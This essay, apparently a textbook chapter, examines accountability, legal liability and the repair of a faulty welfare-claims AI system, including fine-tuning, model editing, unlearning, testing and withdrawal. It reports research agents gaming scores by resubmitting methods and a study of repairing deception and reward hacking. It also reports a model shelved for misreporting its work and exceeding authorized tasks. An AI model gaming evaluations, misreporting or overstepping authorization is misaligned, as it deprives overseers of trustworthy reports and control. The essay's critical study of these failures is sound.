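Suppose the investigator has shown that the old guidance page caused the cleaner's claim to be refused. A clerk should have deleted the page in April. The supplier's engineers knew that their search software ignores dates. The manager gave caseworkers four and a half minutes per claim, and one of them signed without comparing the limit with the current rules. Each of these people contributed a little to the refusal, and each can point to what the others did.

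Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It is an old problem in large organisations, but machine learning makes it worse. When a judge gives an unfair sentence, people know whose decision it was even if they can't see into the judge's mind. Nobody wrote the rule behind a trained system's refusal, so people can't trace it to one person in the same way. Even a perfect explanation of the network would only show how the refusal came about, not who is responsible for it.

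That argument is strongest for causes in training, where a responsibility gap is most likely. If thousands of caseworkers' old decisions each contributed slightly to the error, it would be absurd to blame the caseworkers. The argument is much weaker for the guidance page, because the investigation led to a task that somebody had or that the manager should have assigned. Even when the cause lies in training, people chose the data, decided which tests to run and released the resulting system, and others can ask whether they did so carefully.

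*The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) uses a distinction from the political philosopher Jeremy Waldron. *Forensic* accountability looks back at a particular event, asking who caused it and whether they deserve blame. *Agent* accountability applies when one party delegates a task to another, the agent, who then has to report on it. The supplier may be fully accountable to the office in the second sense, reporting every month on the terms they agreed, while the cleaner gets no account from anyone.

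As with harm done by an AI agent, the manager may owe the cleaner an account of a refusal that wasn't the manager's fault, and can give it before the investigation ends. (Lechterman mentions the view that we are also accountable in this way for our subordinates and pets.) The investigation matters more for deciding who repairs the fault and who bears the cost. These may be different people, since the supplier may be the only one who can make the search software check dates, while the office owes the cleaner her money.

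According to Lechterman, accountability breaks down when people disagree about who must answer to whom and by what standard, or when those who must answer can't. The office can prevent much of the disagreement by naming an owner for each layer before the system goes live. The clerk's department would own the guidance pages, the supplier the search software and the weights, and the manager the instructions and the time allowed per claim. The office can also keep logs so that these owners are able to answer for their layers.

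### What the law requires people to record

The EU's AI Act makes some of this logging mandatory. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. Suppliers and the organisations that use the systems must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The cleaner's appeal might take longer than that, so the benefit office should keep the logs of her refusal until she can no longer challenge it.

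The Act is much less specific about what logs must contain, and lists required entries only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. An office could probably meet the general wording of Article 12 without recording which guidance pages its system retrieved. Without that record, the investigator would never have suspected the old page.

Article 73 requires suppliers to report and investigate serious incidents, including breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Until it has told the authorities, a supplier may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is a good rule for any investigation, because a hurried repair can destroy evidence of the fault. The duties on logs and incidents don't apply yet, and neither do the Act's other high-risk duties. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 didn't require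 a report on the Hugging Face break-in. Its reporting duty covers only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from what a model does outside an evaluation.

### Who pays when nobody can prove the cause

Someone who sues over a faulty product normally has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the damage. With an AI system, that would mean tracing the error without access to the logs. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this easier and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

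A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if

- the company doesn't disclose that evidence
- the product violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage
- or an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

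These rules shift much of the burden of a failed investigation to the company that built the product. If its engineers can't say what caused an error, the company will struggle to rebut the presumption that its system did. Where the law requires a product to be able to record its operation, the directive's preamble gives missing logs as an example of a violation, so a supplier that saves money on logging could lose a case as a result.

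None of this would help the cleaner much. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover discrimination alone or purely financial loss, such as her months without benefit. If those months had made her clinically depressed, she might have a claim against the supplier, though the supplier could reply that the office left the wrong page in the system. She can seek the benefit itself through her appeal, but for any further loss she depends on national rules about the liability of public bodies, which may require her to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

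## Correcting the error and checking that the correction works

The office can fix the fault that caused the cleaner to be refused in a minute, by deleting last year's guidance page. If the fault were in the model's weights, fixing it would take much longer. Suppose the supplier had fine-tuned the model on last year's decisions, and the model had learned last year's income limit from them, along with a tendency to refuse people with two jobs. An engineer could not find the old limit in the weights and replace it with the new one.

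### Why there is no faulty line

The toy system with two weights is an exception. It refused poor claimants without a payslip because w₂ was −3. An engineer can turn those refusals into grants by changing w₂ to −1. Since there are only four possible claims, she can then check that the other three come out as before. In a large network, each weight contributes to many outputs. The weights that lead to the cleaner's refusal also help the model read letters and add up incomes, so changing them affects unrelated claims.

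The cause of an error in training can be just as spread out. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models used goblins and gremlins in metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) contrasts this with bugs that can be traced to a specific change, because "model behavior is shaped by many small incentives". eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* reports that training had rewarded such metaphors in one optional personality, "Nerdy", and that the habit spread to the rest of the system, partly because OpenAI reused the model's own answers to train later versions. A software executive quoted in the article described the fix as an instruction never to talk about goblins.

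### The available repairs

An instruction like that is one of several possible repairs. The times in this table are rough.

| Repair | Speed | Reach | Side effects | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an output | Hours | Only outputs that the filter recognises | Holds up some correct outputs | Easy |
| Change the instructions | Minutes | Every claim, if the model follows them | Can change other proposals | Easy |
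| Train the model further | Hours to weeks | Claims like the training examples, and often others | Can change behaviour on any subject | Only by restoring saved weights |
| Edit a stored fact | Minutes to hours | Often little more than the edited wording | Related facts stay out of date, and damage builds up over many edits | Restoring saved weights works, but a further edit may not |
| Unlearn some data | Hours to days | The chosen texts and similar ones | The model loses things it should keep | Later training may undo it by accident |
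| Retrain without the data | Weeks to months | Everything the model learned from the data | Produces a new model with its own faults | Easy if the supplier keeps the old model |
| Return to an earlier version | Minutes to hours | Everything that has changed since | Brings back old faults | Easy |
| Withdraw the system | At once, if people can take over | Every output | Claimants wait longer | Easy |

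The office should start with a quick fix, such as sending every proposed refusal of a person with two jobs to a caseworker. It can keep this fix in place until the supplier has a lasting repair that passes its tests. Returning to an earlier version worked for OpenAI when GPT-4o became too flattering, but here an earlier version might also have learned an old income limit.

### Training the model further

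The usual way to repair a fault in the weights is to fine-tune the model on claims paired with the right proposals. In a common variant, each example contains a better and a worse answer, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well such repairs work when AI agents design them. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. They tried to fix ten faults, one at a time, including deception, flattery, social bias and invented claims. For up to 48 hours, each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, looked at the scores and tried again.

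Each fault had three to five public tests. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 40% honest answers to 85% has closed 0.45/0.60, or 75%, of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the result on just one test.

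The agents reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic, so the weakest repair left most of the fault in place. The leading method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and beat the untrained model in nearly all of the researchers' simulated conversations. But when the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. A supplier who trains the benefit model to pass one fixed set of claims may likewise find that the improvement doesn't carry over to other claims.

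The check for side effects was fairly weak. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions, and rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below that of the untrained model. With 200 or 300 questions per test, the check could catch only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. The repair for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success, lowered the mathematics score by 10 points and still passed.

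Instruction-following fell in all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten would be falls only about once in a thousand times. The results aren't quite independent, because some of the repairs started from the same model, but the repairs probably did weaken instruction-following. That would matter to the benefit office, whose system has to follow the office's instructions on every claim.

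The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. A supplier who repairs the model in May and trains it to read a new form in June should therefore retest the repair afterwards.

### What the comparison with human researchers shows

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed ideas, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

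However, the people couldn't try out and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of so many also makes the result look better than it is. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the side-effect check and scored above zero. That is less surprising given that an idea scored zero if even one test showed no improvement, and nobody could revise it afterward. Anthropic's most striking figures, in which the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and humans closed 20%, compare the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. The agents' lead over the best human proposal was about 20%.

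The comparison shows that agents can search through many possible repairs cheaply, at about $4 an hour, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. It doesn't show that agents have better ideas than people, or that they would do better if both could experiment. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison either. They propose that people choose the tests, agents look for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

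Someone also has to know what to test for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research can contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that the problem is solved. This is most likely where people can't easily judge the work. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such tasks. They first called their study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". The fault of refusing people with two jobs was not well-characterised until the cleaner appealed.

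### Editing a stored fact

If the model has learned last year's income limit, it seems wasteful to retrain it for the sake of one number. *Model editing* tries to change a single fact directly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, describe the usual method. Researchers first find the word and the layer of the network where a change in the internal values most strongly affects the answer. Let k be the values that enter this layer at that word, and m the values that would have to come out for the model to give the new answer. If W is the layer's block of weights, they look for a change Δ that minimises

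‖(W + Δ)k − m‖ + λ × (the same mismatch for a sample of unrelated facts).

The first term inserts the new fact, the second protects the others, and λ sets the balance between them.

After researchers edit a model's answer to a question, the model usually gives the new answer. To test whether edited models had learned more than that answer, Liu and colleagues tried nine editing methods on sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", where the edit had replaced "French" with "English". On one standard dataset, the well-known method MEMIT made the model Llama-3-8B give the new answer 98.2% of the time. The edited model also gave the new answer 69.4% of the time when the sentence ended in "is not".

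Liu and colleagues overstate this result when they write that all nine methods collapsed on all four datasets. On one dataset, the edited Llama models completed the negated sentence with the new answer less than 9% of the time. "English" is also a natural way to finish "is not" if the model still stores French as Danielle Darrieux's mother language. Their other test is more convincing. They asked another edited model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether statements like "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true. After editing with MEMIT, the model gave the new answer to 93.4% of the original questions but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly.

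Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, call this kind of failure *surface compliance*. The edited model produces the new answer when it writes freely, but picks the old one when both appear in a multiple-choice question. They also show how much the usual scoring can overstate an editing method's success. Many studies give the model the correct beginning of the answer during testing. The editing method UltraEdit had a success rate of 89.9% with this help and 58.5% without it.

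Editing a fact in a model often leaves the facts that depend on it unchanged. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of 5,000 edits, each with 10 to 15 related questions, in which methods that change the model's weights updated fewer than half of the related facts. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. Damage from editing also accumulates. *KLOD* (2026) cites studies in which models lost earlier edits, or got worse at other tasks, as the number of edits grew. Gu and colleagues found that repeated edits left traces that made it permanently harder to restore the model's original knowledge.

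The office can avoid all this for the income limit by leaving it to ordinary code, as suggested earlier.

### Unlearning

*Unlearning* tries to remove the influence of particular training data. Ideally, the model would end up behaving as if the supplier had trained it without those data from the start. Since nobody wants to pay for that retraining, the usual methods run training partly in reverse. They minimise

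L = L_forget + λ × L_retain,

where L_forget gets smaller as the model gets *worse* at predicting the texts it should forget, and L_retain gets larger if the model changes on the texts it should keep.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested methods for making a 6-billion-parameter model forget selected texts. At the gentlest setting, one common method reduced accuracy from 78.9% to 71.0% on the texts to be forgotten and from 65.5% to 58.5% on the texts to be kept, a drop nearly as large. Methods that did less harm also made the model forget less.

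A short round of fine-tuning on the forgotten texts then brought the accuracy back to about 77%. That alone is weak evidence that the model had kept the information, because a model that had never seen those texts could learn them too. Fine-tuning on unrelated text can also bring forgotten material back, though more slowly in these experiments, and the model's internal values had often changed little. These two findings are stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly suppresses information. They found one case of targeted forgetting that they couldn't reverse, which they call only "seemingly" irreversible.

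*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. The researchers calculated the general direction in which unlearning had shifted a model's internal values, then used it to recover much of the supposedly lost knowledge without retraining.

A model can also infer a forgotten fact from related facts it still has. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes this problem and proposes removing some of the supporting facts as well. If a claimant asks the office to delete her diagnosis, and the supplier makes the model forget the doctor's letter but not her weekly trips to a dialysis clinic, the model can still infer that she has kidney disease. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) point out in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that somebody first has to decide which texts to remove, and that this choice determines both what the model can forget and what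 else the procedure damages.

More generally, a behaviour can disappear from every test but remain in the model. A test shows what the model does with certain inputs, and training can teach it to respond differently to those inputs without removing whatever produced the behaviour. Another update, an unusual claim or a different language may then bring it back. If the law requires the office to delete personal data, the office should keep the data out of the training set, because it may never be able to show that unlearning removed them.

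### Testing the repair

Suppose the supplier has trained the model further so that it no longer refuses people for having two jobs. The office could test the repair as follows:

1. Run the cleaner's original claim as many times as the zero-failure calculation requires.
2. Run reworded versions, for example with the payslips in a different order or "shifts" instead of "hours".
3. Run new claims from other people with two jobs and an income under the limit. The supplier must not have trained on them.
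4. Run claims from people with two jobs and an income *over* the limit, which the system should still refuse.
5. Run claims that have nothing to do with second jobs, and compare the results with those from before the repair.

Step 4 is easy to forget, but a model that had learned to grant every claim mentioning two jobs would pass the first three steps. Liu and colleagues make the same criticism of editing research, whose tests rarely include cases where the new answer would be wrong.

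Step 5 has to cover a lot, since training on one subject can change behaviour on others. Suppose the office makes 20 unrelated checks, on handwriting, housing costs, the tone of letters, the treatment of people born abroad and so on. It raises an alarm whenever a result is so much worse than before that chance alone would produce it only 5% of the time. If the repair has damaged nothing and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

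1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

So the office will probably get a false alarm even if the repair is harmless. It could use a stricter threshold of 0.25% per check (5% divided by 20 checks), which lowers the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but then it will miss more real damage. As an invented example, suppose the repair reduces the accuracy on housing claims from 95% to 90%, and the office compares 200 claims from before the repair with 200 others from after. It would notice the damage about 60% of the time at the 5% threshold, but only about 18% of the time at the stricter one. To get back to 60%, it would need about 520 claims from each period.

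The office can get by with less work if it keeps the 5% threshold for the first round and repeats only the checks that raised an alarm, using fresh claims. A harmless change would fail both rounds of any given check only 0.25% of the time. If the second round has 500 claims on each side, the office would catch the damage to housing claims about 55% of the time, and it would usually have to repeat only one or two of the 20 checks. Running the same claims through the old and new versions also helps, because differences between claimants then can't be mistaken for an effect of the repair.

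Testing on fresh claims also guards against choosing a repair that scored well by luck. If the supplier tries 20 repairs and delivers the one with the best score, part of that score is luck. In Chen and colleagues' study, a monitoring program and a later review identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a better score.

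### People already harmed

Repairing the system corrects decisions on future claims, but it doesn't pay people who were wrongly refused before the repair. To find them, the office has to work out which claims the fault would have affected and search its records for them.

This is straightforward for the old guidance page, which could only have affected people whose income lay between last year's limit and this year's. If 2,000 people with such incomes applied while the page was online, and the system wrongly refused 5% of them, the office needs to find about 100 refusals. These numbers are invented too. Ordinary code can list every refusal in that income range, and at half an hour each, caseworkers could decide 100 claims again in about 50 hours.

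A vaguer fault, such as harshness towards people with irregular incomes, has no such boundary. At 300 refusals a day, six months would produce roughly 36,000 to review, or 18,000 hours of work. The office could first recheck a random sample to learn how common the error was and which kinds of claim it affected, then move on to the people most likely to have lost money. It can use the repaired system to decide which files to review first, but a person should make the new decisions, since the repaired system has its own errors.

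The office should reopen these cases itself instead of waiting for appeals. Many of the people affected don't know that anything went wrong, and those who have since lost their homes may be the hardest to reach. The people affected need the money they missed, and often compensation for the resulting losses, such as interest on a loan they took out to pay the rent.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how long correcting an error can take. From 2015, the government looked for overpaid benefits by comparing the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. Where the two didn't match and the person couldn't document their earnings, the system divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. A student who earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and lived on benefits in the second would appear to have earned A$500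 in each fortnight when she earned nothing, and the government would demand money back.

The scheme used a simple calculation rather than machine learning, so officials could switch it off without retraining anything. In November 2019 they stopped relying on averaged income alone, and the Federal Court of Australia declared one such debt unlawful. In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million. A royal commission reported in 2023 on how the scheme had come about. In September 2025, nearly six years after officials stopped relying on averaged income alone, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

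### Withdrawing the system

Sometimes the best correction is to stop using a system, or not to release it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

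The model had improved in another respect. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Training the model to be less lazy may well have contributed to that risk, since a model that learns to keep going when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when the obstacle is a missing permission.

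Outsiders can't judge how serious the problems were. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but that the original *Wall Street Journal* report didn't identify the evaluations. Still, the company's tests served their purpose, because it gave up a planned product after they went badly.

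OpenAI's decision was easier than the benefit office's would be. The public had never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so no customer depended on it and no past decisions needed reopening. If the office switches its system off, 1,000 claims still arrive the next day, and its ten caseworkers can properly decide only about 150 of them.

The office can prepare for this before anything goes wrong. It can withdraw the system from one kind of claim at a time, pay people provisionally while they wait, and arrange to borrow trained staff from other offices. It also helps if caseworkers decide some claims each week without the system, so they still know how. Without such preparations, a manager who learns of a serious fault may keep the system running because she has no other way to pay people.
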